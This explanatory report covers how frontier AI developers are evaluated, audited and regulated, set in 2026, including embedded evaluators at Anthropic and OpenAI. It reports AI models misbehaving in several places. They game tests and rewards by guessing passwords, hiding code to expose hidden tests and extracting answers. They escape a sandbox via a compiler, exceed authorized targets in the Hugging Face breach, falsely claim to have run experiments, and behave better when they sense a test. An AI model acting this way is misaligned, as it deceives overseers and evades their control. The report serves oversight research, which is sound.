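# What outside assurance of frontier AI systems requires: evaluations, audits, binding rules and incident reporting

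## What is assurance, and what would make it complete?

In AI oversight, assurance is justified confidence among people outside a company that its claims about safety and security are true and adequate. Much of the vocabulary comes from financial auditing, where investors who cannot inspect a firm's books rely on an auditor to do so. The firms here are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models and include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Several laws identify them by a threshold of 10^26 computing operations.

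Outsiders see little of how these companies build and test their models, so customers, insurers and legislators depend heavily on what the companies choose to disclose. Some of the secrecy is justified. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions details that could help malicious actors and commercially sensitive figures on computing power and training. Outside testers gained more access during 2026, but in November Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* still found that much of the testing took place inside the companies.

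The definition includes "adequate" because a claim can be true but worthless. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) imagine a company announcing that it thought about safety before deploying its system. An outsider could confirm that and learn almost nothing. The definition includes "justified" because people can also be confident for bad reasons. Accountants use the term "expectations gap" for the public's tendency to believe that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, when the auditor has undertaken to do much less.

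### The terms, worked through one claim

Suppose a developer announces that its new model cannot materially help a novice build a biological weapon. How would each kind of scrutiny apply to that claim?

An *evaluation* measures some property of a model, or how well its safeguards hold. Evaluators might ask the model laboratory troubleshooting questions and compare its answers with those of specialists, or give one group of novices the model and another only a search engine, and see how far each gets. They would also want a version of the model without its trained refusals, because when a model declines to answer, they learn little about what it could do if the refusals failed. The result holds for the version, the prompts and the time the testers had, and that time can be short. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests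 models for biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with the Astra model before its release and got four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions, an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty.

An *audit* checks a company's claims, systems and practices against a stated standard, using non-public evidence. An auditor of the weapon claim would check whether customers got the same model that the evaluators tested, whether staff ran other tests that came out worse, and whether the safeguards were switched on for everyone. The auditor would also compare the result with the company's safety framework, its published statement of which dangers it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a given level. This work requires logs, decision records and interviews as well as a model to query. An audit usually includes evaluations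 and what Brundage and colleagues call verification, which means confirming one specific claim or figure.

People often confuse the words "evaluation" and "audit". Some years ago METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published *Clarifying METR's auditing role* to explain that it had not meant to claim it had audited anything. Its work has since moved closer to auditing. Brundage and colleagues count its review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits at AAL-1, the lowest of their four AI Assurance Levels. The levels range from time-limited audits of a system (AAL-1) to continuous checks designed to withstand deception by the company (AAL-4).

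*Certification* lets others rely on a judgment without reading the reasoning behind it. A certifier attests that the model, or the company, meets a published standard. Underwriters Laboratories has long done this for consumer products, and manufacturers pay for the mark because buyers avoid goods without one. A certificate for an AI model would need to expire easily. If the developer retrains the model, or removes a filter for some customers, nobody should keep citing the earlier finding about novices and weapons. Brundage and colleagues propose that certificates name the model version and safety configuration they are based on, and that certifiers flag or downgrade them once either changes.

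*Regulation* is the use of legal power. A legislature could require every large developer to test whether its models help people make weapons before releasing them, or ban the release of models above a set level of risk. It could also give an agency the power to fine developers that disobey. Such rules can require people to produce knowledge about a model and attach consequences to what they find, but the rules don't produce that knowledge themselves.

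Assurance is the justified belief that these activities are supposed to give a sceptical outsider, for example about whether a system could help novices build weapons. It comes in degrees, and financial auditors distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance. Brundage and colleagues place reasonable assurance at AAL-2, a level above what they considered the best existing practice in AI in January 2026.

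### Who does the assessing, and on whose terms

In a first-party assessment, the developer examines itself. Some companies have internal audit departments that are separate from the product teams, but Brundage and colleagues consider these too close to the company to give credible assurance on their own. In a second-party assessment, a customer examines the system, as when a hospital tests a model before buying it. The customer has good reason to be careful, but it may see little beyond the product and will care mostly about its own use. A third-party assessor is neither the developer nor its customer.

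Meeting that last definition does not establish that an assessor is independent in practice. OpenAI and Anthropic have assessed each other's systems, and each was literally a third party, although the two are direct competitors. More commonly, the assessor is a nonprofit or consultancy working under contract with the developer. Such an assessor is formally independent because it is a separate organization, but its independence in practice depends on who controls the scope of the work, access to evidence, publication of findings and the assessor's income.

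Describing an assessor as "an independent nonprofit" does not show the scope of its work or its freedom to publish, and these can differ even between assessors of the same company. METR and SecureBio are both outside nonprofits, and both were reviewing Anthropic's risks in October 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported that SecureBio was doing narrowly scoped work and needed Anthropic's approval to publish. METR could publish its findings on risks, incidents and practices without a veto, subject to redactions in narrow categories that it was free to criticize in public.

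Control over access can matter just as much. When OpenAI announced four outside assessors in November, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI would choose which employees one of them, Apollo Research, could speak to. OpenAI replied, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that assessors could ask to speak to others. That is a real concession, but OpenAI still decides whether to grant the request.

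Income is the hardest of the four to define, because it includes more than money. NPR noted that Accenture, the consulting firm Anthropic chose as an evaluator, also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote its tools to enterprises. METR takes no payment from AI companies, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Yet it still needs access to companies' models to evaluate them, and it has disclosed that working with unpublished models, and using companies' products without paying for all the computing power, gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms with them. Brundage and colleagues point out that even if payment never depends on the result, an auditor may suspect that the next contract does.

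The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, tried to set out substantive conditions in its September open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories ask developers to choose evaluators that they neither own nor govern, that have no other significant business with them, and that keep full editorial control. They also ask for several evaluating organizations at each company, openness about methods and terms, protection against retaliation (including funding that continues after an unflattering report), and access equal to that of the company's own highly privileged employees. Accenture's position at Anthropic seems hard to reconcile with the condition about other business.

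### The four jobs of a complete regime

Even if an assessor met every one of those conditions, the public might still be badly protected, because the conditions concern only the assessor's independence. Brundage and colleagues say that frontier safety requires standards, incentives for companies to follow them, and evidence that they do. These requirements can be divided further, because gathering evidence and judging it are separate tasks that different people may perform, and an incentive needs somebody able to impose it. A complete regime therefore has four jobs: set a standard, obtain evidence, judge the evidence, and act on the judgment.

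The weapon claim needs all four. "Materially" and "novice" have no fixed meaning, so somebody has to decide how much help, to whom, is too much. If the developer alone decides, it can change the limit as a model approaches it. Whoever gathers the evidence needs access to everything that bears on the claim, including models that the company uses internally and may never release. Judging the evidence is a separate task because people can reach different verdicts from the same numbers. If the model doubled a novice's chance of completing some laboratory step from 5% to 10%, one reader would call that material and another would point out that nine novices in ten still failed. And if an outsider concludes that the claim is false, somebody must have the power to delay the release, withdraw the model or impose a penalty, because an evaluator's report can only embarrass the company into acting.

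Doing one of these jobs well does not make up for doing another badly. Better laboratory trials won't prevent a release that nobody has the authority to stop, and a regulator that can impose large fines is of little use if it sees only what the company sends. The four jobs don't require four separate institutions, but problems arise when the company being examined judges itself.

Assurance can be complete without eliminating all risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned, observes that even perfectly designed policies will not prevent every serious harm. It therefore calls for a system for reporting adverse events after release. Incidents also provide evidence, some of which is unavailable before release.

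At present the jobs are scattered across quite different bodies:

- Developers write the safety frameworks, run most of the tests and decide whether to release.
- METR measures what models can do autonomously, reviews companies' risk assessments and investigates incidents.
- Apollo Research studies whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions; thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes its four-month assessment at OpenAI, which also covers whether OpenAI would detect such behavior.
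- AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, develops and promotes standards for auditing frontier companies; Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, directs it.
- The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests frontier models, often before release.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is its American counterpart, within the Department of Commerce. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, whose first joint test with the British, of a Claude model in 2024, FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* described.
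- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.
- US states, California and New York above all, have passed their own laws on frontier developers. In September 2026 Newsom signed one law on standards for independent verification organizations, private bodies that would assess AI safety, and another that creates a registry of evaluators.

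### The dispute in autumn 2026

By October 2026 hardly anyone in the debate opposed outside evaluation. Anthropic and OpenAI had pledged to host evaluators, and the White House accord of September 29, which was not legally binding, committed its signatories to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. People disagreed about how to ensure that evaluation happened and what other measures should accompany it.

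The first argument for leaving assurance voluntary is that the field is young. In a statement to NPR, which Boise State Public Radio carried, OpenAI said that there are no standards for embedded evaluations yet, and that it expects to help establish best practices by sharing what it learns. Legislating now might write immature tests into law. Compulsion could also damage the relationship between assessors and the organizations they assess. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that organizations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only to satisfy a law, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. METR's terms at Anthropic are the strongest evidence for the voluntary approach, since no statute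 required them. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported that Anthropic likened the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. That comparison is slightly awkward for the voluntary side, because bank examiners answer to a regulator and are not there at the bank's invitation.

Others would make audits the main instrument. Brundage and colleagues argue that governments struggle to hire and keep the necessary experts and to keep pace with new models, while private auditors can pay more and specialize. Spreading the work among private firms also keeps any single institution, including the state, from holding too much power over AI. Insurers, investors and large customers already have reasons to prefer a developer that has passed an audit, which could encourage developers to undergo one. Brundage and colleagues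 still want public bodies to accredit auditors and punish negligent ones, and they describe auditing as a complement to regulation. They also concede that if only some companies take part, the careful ones bear the cost while the public remains exposed to the rest.

Those who want audits as one layer under binding law first argue that evaluators have too little bargaining power. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that companies can almost dictate terms to evaluators, and that the law should require evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Jefferson Public Radio quoted Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California assemblymember, as saying that evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Supporters of binding law can also point to the history of drug regulation, since the United States made approval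 of new drugs mandatory only after a medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937. Bommasani and colleagues set out the layered approach under the motto "trust but verify", combining public disclosure, third-party evaluation, whistleblower protection and adverse event reporting, although they endorsed no particular bill.

The second and third positions are closer than their slogans suggest, since both assume some public authority behind the auditor. They differ more from the voluntary approach, and that disagreement depends largely on whether an evaluator can in fact deliver a damaging report and still expect further invitations. Of the few relevant cases, the most informative so far is the report by METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, on the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The two groups stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually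 got. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that they also said the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

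## What do a company's own evaluations show?

Outside assessors tend to start work only days or weeks before a release. Most of the published evidence about a model comes from the developer's own staff, who test successive versions throughout training. Developers publish their results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, is a useful example because Anthropic is fairly open in it about its choices. The two names refer to one model. Fable 5.1 is the public version, with filters that block dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser filters, and Anthropic gives only vetted users direct access to it.

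### A biological weapons evaluation, step by step

Evaluation starts with a threat model, which describes who might do harm and how the AI would help them. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model has "CB-1" capabilities if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known weapon with catastrophic potential. It has "CB-2" capabilities if it could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon. Anthropic already treated its recent models as having CB-1 capabilities, so the open question in September was whether a model had CB-2 capabilities.

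Anthropic wrote these definitions and can rewrite them. The commentator thezvi objected in *Claude Opus 4.8* when Anthropic narrowed CB-2. The earlier wording covered models that could significantly help threat actors in general, while the new wording covers only models that could replace scarce experts. In its policy, Anthropic called the change a revision, but in the system card for Opus 4.8 it called the change a clarification. The narrower wording gives testers something more definite to look for, but a model has to do more to meet it.

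Testers can't ask a model to develop a real weapon, so they choose tasks that resemble parts of that work. For CB-2, Anthropic used a problem from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. The model receives a set of RNA sequences, each with a score from an unexplained experiment. It must predict the scores of other sequences, then design new ones that score as high as possible. Dyno has given the same problem to 57 people from the leading edge of the American job market in machine learning and biology. It has never published the sequences, so a model cannot have memorized them. Anthropic describes success as a necessary but insufficient sign that a model can design novel biological sequences. The company also decides which tests to drop, and no outsider has to agree. It plans to retire one on evading the screening of DNA orders because it doubts that a good score means the designs would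 work in a laboratory, which seems a sensible reason.

Another issue is elicitation, the effort to draw out everything a model can do. Human testers mostly worked with an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot without trained refusals, while Anthropic ran the automated CB-2 tests on the final version. On the RNA problem, it allowed two hours of tool use and a million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) for each of eight attempts. Human participants had been told to spend at most two to three hours. When Anthropic gave the model 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded reports of an older model's attempts, its results improved on every measure. The score therefore depends partly on how much time and help the company allows, and a weapons program would be unlikely to stop after two hours.

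The choice of snapshot also mattered, because the helpful-only version occasionally refused or underperformed. Anthropic suspects that this version's scientific weaknesses were somewhat worse than the final model's. It says it saw similar weaknesses in the final model, but that the difference modestly lowers its confidence.

Scoring also leaves room for judgment. Anthropic originally reported how well the model's predictions correlated with the true values across all sequences, and how well its single best design performed. Beginning with the previous model, Mythos 5, it emphasized predictions for the top 5% of sequences and the median design, which separate recent models more clearly. It kept its pass marks on the old measures for consistency and set none for the new ones. For the human-run tests, experts developed catastrophic scenarios with the model's help and rated its usefulness from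 0 to 4. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert and a third gave it 0, so the result depends a good deal on whom the company invites. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time. Nobody gave it a 4, the mark for a world-leading expert.

Anthropic then compared the automated results with what it calls benchmarks of notable capability:

| Test | Benchmark | Result for Mythos 5.1 |
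|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks (CB-1) | Score above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images (CB-1) | Experts' average, 0.221 | 0.58 |
| DNA screening evasion (CB-1) | All criteria met for ten pathogens out of ten, by at least one method | One out of ten |
| RNA prediction and design (CB-2) | 75th percentile of human participants; a higher mark at the top human score | Passed the 75th percentile on both parts |
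| Predicting whether altered viral shells assemble (CB-2) | A specialized protein model, applied naively | Passed |

Mythos 5.1 passed at least the lower benchmark on every automated CB-2 test, but Anthropic concluded that it had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. The deciding evidence came from human testers, who reported that the model rarely produced new ideas, reassured users about obstacles until challenged, sometimes misrepresented the findings of published studies, and wrote laboratory plans that ignored practical constraints.

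One exercise arguably supported the opposite conclusion. Five PhD biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to work out how to protect crops from an engineered pathogen. The graders could not reliably tell the plant specialists' work from the general microbiologists', and the best generalist team outscored a specialist team on every measure. Anthropic accepted that the generalists had largely overcome the expertise gap, though the specialists kept a modest edge. The exercise doesn't settle the CB-2 question, because the specialists were not world leaders and the task was defensive, but a different panel could have read the same evidence less favorably.

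Anthropic had sounded less certain in June. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 called the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced threat actors. Going by thezvi's summary of the threshold's old wording, that sounds very much like a crossing.

Finally, the company decides whether to release the model. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with filters that check conversations in real time, limits on who can get exemptions, rewards for people who report ways around the filters, and the wider restrictions on biology research that it had introduced with Mythos 5. Anthropic itself judged the remaining CB-1 risk low but not negligible, and decided that this was low enough for release. Crossing a threshold doesn't necessarily stop a release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced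 on September 3 that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and OpenAI released the model that day with stronger protections.

### What insiders can see

Much of what Anthropic reported in September would have been very hard to learn from outside. While training Mythos 5.1, its staff noticed that some practice environments were rewarding bad behavior. These environments set tasks behind a login screen without supplying a password, and the model was rewarded when it guessed common passwords or, in extreme cases, created new access keys. Staff then built a separate test from environments without this flaw, and every production Claude model tried to get past the login in every run. After auditing its computer-use environments, Anthropic flagged around half as encouraging or allowing such hacks and temporarily removed them from future training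 runs. An outsider with ordinary access to the finished model might have seen it guess passwords, but could not have seen that training had rewarded the guessing.

Insiders can also examine a model's internal activity. In one coding session, an early snapshot of a model wrote that it had run simulations, although it could not run code. Anthropic used a tool that translates internal activity into text, and the tool's output described an invented experiment. Such output gives investigators a lead they would not get from the model's answer alone, but it does not prove what goes on inside the model.

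Some tests depend on confidential data that few companies would give to outsiders. For a benchmark called CoBench, Anthropic gives a model a past snapshot of its codebase, logs and internal messages and asks it to find the causes of problems that engineers later solved. Developers can also test a model repeatedly during training and change it before release, and they employ many of the people who know how to run such tests. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, estimates that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. She sees this as a reason to fund independent institutes, but until they exist, it is also a reason to take internal testing seriously.

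Even with their greater access, insiders can miss problems. During outside testing, a partner found that Fable 5.1 had exploited a compiler to read files outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. This happened once in thousands of trials. The partner then searched its records and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing. Anthropic rated the incident low severity, but acknowledged that its internal evaluations had missed both this and its more serious cybersecurity incidents, which external evaluators had caught.

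### Could an internal audit department check the testers?

An internal audit department would check whether the testing, the safeguards and the release decision worked as the company claims, while a testing team examines what a model can do. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes a department whose chief audit executive reports directly to the board. The board would approve the audit plan, and the auditors would have no part in building or launching models. In principle, they could see anything in the company.

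Auditors could examine three levels: the model, the surrounding systems and the company's governance. For the model, they would check whether dangerous-capability tests reflect real behavior and whether filters withstand attack. This gives the most direct evidence about the danger, but it requires scarce specialists, slows releases and goes out of date quickly as people find new attacks. For the surrounding systems, they would test access controls, monitoring, incident response and protection against theft of the model. They could establish whether staff would detect a successful attack on the filters, but not how often such attacks succeed. For governance, they would ask who can approve a release, what information those people receive and whether anyone can override them. This is the cheapest work and its findings last longest, but it can miss technical problems. Gomez and colleagues give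 the example of Equifax, the credit-reporting company, which had documented its risks and incident-handling procedures before its 2017 breach but had still failed to fix known vulnerabilities.

At Anthropic, such auditors could have asked who approved the new CB-2 wording, whether anyone had seen the relevant scores before changing the measures, and what evidence showed that the helpful-only snapshot was representative. The testing team can answer these questions too, but it would be assessing its own work.

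Employees who audit their own company know its systems and can handle secrets safely, but outsiders may accuse them of lacking independence, and a former safety engineer might end up auditing controls he or she designed. An outside firm looks more independent, but sensitive material has to leave the company's systems, and the firm may also sell the company consulting services. The proposal favors a mixture, in which an internal chief directs the work and brings in specialists.

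Companies in most industries audit their high-risk areas about once a year, but frontier developers make a major release roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit of model testing could miss two or three releases. Gomez and colleagues therefore recommend rapid reviews lasting six to eight weeks, and more frequent audits after serious incidents or for the highest-risk areas. Both would take time from the safety staff whose work the auditors are checking.

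Such a department could correct a lot of carelessness and tell directors things managers would rather keep from them. But the directors run the same company, and the arrangement doesn't require them to publish what they learn.

### Problems that every tester has

Some failures of evaluation have little to do with anyone's motives. METR (2026) found one in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR usually measures a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR estimates this from more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests,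 and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored those attempts. If it counted them as failures, which is its normal rule, the time horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If it counted them as successes, the estimate was more than 270 hours. If it excluded them, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

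None of the three ways to score a cheating attempt is clearly right. Counting it as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with a skill that the task was not meant to test. Discarding such attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR did not regard any of the resulting figures as a robust measurement.

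Tests also become less useful as models improve. Anthropic did not run its older automated tests of AI research ability on Mythos 5.1, because recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of them. The company now bases its judgment that the model could not replace its researchers mainly on what those researchers saw in daily use. Their observations are relevant evidence, but much harder for outsiders to reproduce than the results of automated tests.

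A more troubling problem is evaluation awareness, a model's tendency to recognize that it is being tested, which may lead it to behave better than it would elsewhere. In an experimental OpenAI training run, evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. Newer results from Anthropic are mixed. In September, Anthropic measured how often Mythos 5.1 mentioned a grader during training when the prompt hadn't referred to one. It did so in most of the long coding exercises at the start of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, but the rate didn't rise much afterward. In exercises about safety and honesty, the rate was around 5% by the end. These figures cover only what the model wrote. Tools for reading its internal activity suggested that it sometimes represented a conversation as a test without saying so.

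Researchers aren't sure how to measure a model's unspoken awareness that it is being tested. In June, Anthropic compared several methods, including two ways of reading the model's internal activity and asking it afterward how likely it was that the exchange had been a test. Each method could distinguish tests from real use to some degree, but their results agreed only weakly. Anthropic then suppressed three internal patterns associated with evaluation awareness in 200 test scenarios, and misaligned behavior rose modestly. Only one of the three had a clear effect, and suppressing some unrelated patterns, as a control, also changed behavior. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the size of the problem, but it suggests that ordinary test results overstate how well the model behaves.

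Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted by NPR, wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in situations where they believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research was less pessimistic. He agreed that results may not carry over to other settings, but thought there was strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal. The two views are compatible, since Mallen was talking about present systems and Selsam about a trend. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution to it that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

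Sol cheated and concealed misbehavior rather openly, and OpenAI's monitoring caught incidents of this, which suggested to METR that OpenAI would also catch something worse. METR might worry more if a later model appeared to misbehave much less, because that model could have learned to evade the monitors. Testers cannot distinguish evasion from real improvement in a normal pre-release evaluation, and would need deep access to the company's internal systems to do so.

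Evaluations can also miss dangerous behavior because it is rare. Anthropic's automated behavioral audit ran about 4,100 sessions per model. If a dangerous action had a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring in each session, the chance of it occurring at least once during the audit would be about 4%. Across 100 million real sessions, the same rate would produce about a thousand cases. Anthropic accepts that some behaviors are too rare for any feasible number of tests to characterize well.

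### Problems that come from the company's position

Other shortfalls arise because the company that chooses the test also wants to sell the model. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. In its announcement of Astra, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra 0%.

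OpenAI was right to build that test, and a fall from 48% to 0% is unlikely to be chance. But a company can fix a well-known failure without fixing the tendency behind it. To judge whether that had happened here, readers needed to know how closely the test resembled Astra's training. OpenAI did not clarify how its alignment tests related to training until it changed the system card on September 9, after it had begun releasing the model.

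The company also sets the release schedule. Palisade Research's head of policy, Dave Kasten, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. The schedule also limits the company's own testing. Anthropic's staff had used Mythos 5.1 less by September than they had used Mythos 5 by the time of their August risk report, and the company acknowledged that this made its evidence on alignment somewhat weaker. It could have waited to gather more, but every week of delay puts a company at a disadvantage to its competitors.

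Finally, the company decides what to disclose. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, told NPR that "transparency is quite poor overall right now." No standards specify what evaluation reports must include, and system cards can contain little about how a developer reached its results. Even a detailed card can omit the evidence that matters most. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research depends partly on whether AI has dramatically accelerated its own progress, and the company reports no sustained doubling of the pace. Anthropic left many of the measurements behind that claim out of the public version of its August risk report because it considers them sensitive. METR, which conducted an outside assessment, broadly agreed about the model's abilities but made clear that it had not verified compliance with any threshold.

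In an unusual check on its own reporting, Anthropic gave another of its models, Mythos 5, access to many internal discussions and asked it whether a near-final draft of the alignment section was fair. The review found no material misrepresentation but listed some omissions, including two further observations related to the sandbox incident and several known gaps in the behavioral audit. Anthropic published the review in the card, so readers at least learn that the two observations exist. It replied that it needed a third party's permission to describe them and that it considered them less concerning than the incident it had reported. A review by the developer's own product is hardly independent, but this one shows how a report can be accurate and still selective.

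Companies do publish some bad news about their own models. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than its recent models, and in August it had raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Those disclosures deserve some credit, but an outsider can't tell how much else there was to disclose.

### Which of these problems could an outsider fix?

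Selective reporting is the easiest problem to fix, provided that an outside evaluator sees everything. The evaluator could compare the published card with the full list of tests, read the sensitive measurements, and state whether they support the company's conclusion without publishing the numbers. It could also record the threshold, measures and time budgets before the results come in, so that any later change would be visible. Drug regulation already uses companies' expertise while limiting some of their discretion. As Hatheway points out, drug companies conduct their own clinical trials, but within a framework that the Food and Drug Administration sets.

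Outsiders also bring tests that insiders did not think of, as the compiler incident showed. They have less influence over timing and thresholds, which they can object to but not set.

Independence alone would not help with cheating, worn-out tests, evaluation awareness or very rare behavior. When its own measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol failed, METR still judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, relying on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Deeper access would help with some of these problems, because an outsider who could inspect training records and internal monitoring would not have to rely on the model's behavior in a test.

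## Is an evaluator independent if the company invites and pays for the work?

Outsiders who want to inspect a developer's training records and internal monitoring usually need the developer's permission. Two companies promised it in September 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with continuing access to its staff and systems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on September 12 that evaluators there would have "employee-like access". A month later, CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that it was still undecided who would fund the evaluators, how much they would see and whom they would report to. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that money was, "as always", part of the problem.

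### What the companies have agreed to

Anthropic began embedded evaluation with Accenture on September 18. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will test models and their safeguards. Each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in building evaluation capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic pays Accenture directly but doesn't present this as an example for others. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) notes that Anthropic called pooled or government funding a better arrangement in the same announcement. The two firms' other commercial tie is a joint business group they announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

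METR arrived in October on much better terms. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic then accepted less control, at least over what METR published. Anthropic is now developing three tiers of access. SecureBio is on the lowest and METR is on the highest, the only tier with employee-like access. Evaluators on the middle tier will receive more information than SecureBio does and have publication rights similar to METR's.

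OpenAI took until November 16 to publish *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies how models behave) and Goodfire (a company that analyzes models' internal workings).

| Arrangement | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and practices | Six staff, with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No veto; narrow redactions |
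| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report | Narrow scope | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models subvert their developers' controls | Six staff for four months; agreed claims, models and periods | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a test of its monitoring | Model snapshots, training records and monitoring records from that run | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
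| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected tests | Editorial control, but nothing about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Researchers working inside the company | Publishes some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

METR's position at Anthropic comes closest to what the two chief executives promised. Transluce, a nonprofit, wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. thezvi noticed that OpenAI presented the November agreements as honoring the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators until the company dismissed him in October, called the pledge "an awkward overpromise" in a post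 that Boise State Public Radio quoted. His verdict may be premature, because OpenAI and Transluce intend to do a broader assessment in early 2027, although they haven't settled the details.

Goodfire's role is hard to count as assurance. thezvi thought it looked a lot like contract work for OpenAI, which seems fair when the findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. The work could still make the models safer.

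### How an honest evaluator can reach a convenient finding

A developer can influence an assessment through its choice of assessor, the scope of the work, the assessor's access to evidence, the payment and the terms of publication. This influence doesn't require anyone to lie, and it is sometimes unintended.

A developer that chooses its own evaluator can reduce its chance of an objection even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose that three competent evaluators each have a 30% chance of objecting to a borderline model, and that they judge independently of one another. If one is picked at random, the chance of an objection is 30%. If the developer can sound out all three and hire the least worried, it faces an objection only when all three would object, which happens less than 3% of the time. The public then hears only the most favorable of three honest opinions. In comments to Jefferson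 Public Radio, Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, drew a parallel with bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. AI developers can get a similar result without shopping so deliberately, because they will tend to invite back the people they found reasonable. At OpenAI the choice extends to individuals, since the company must approve each member of Transluce's embedded team. It may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which are all legitimate concerns, but Transluce still can't send whomever it likes.

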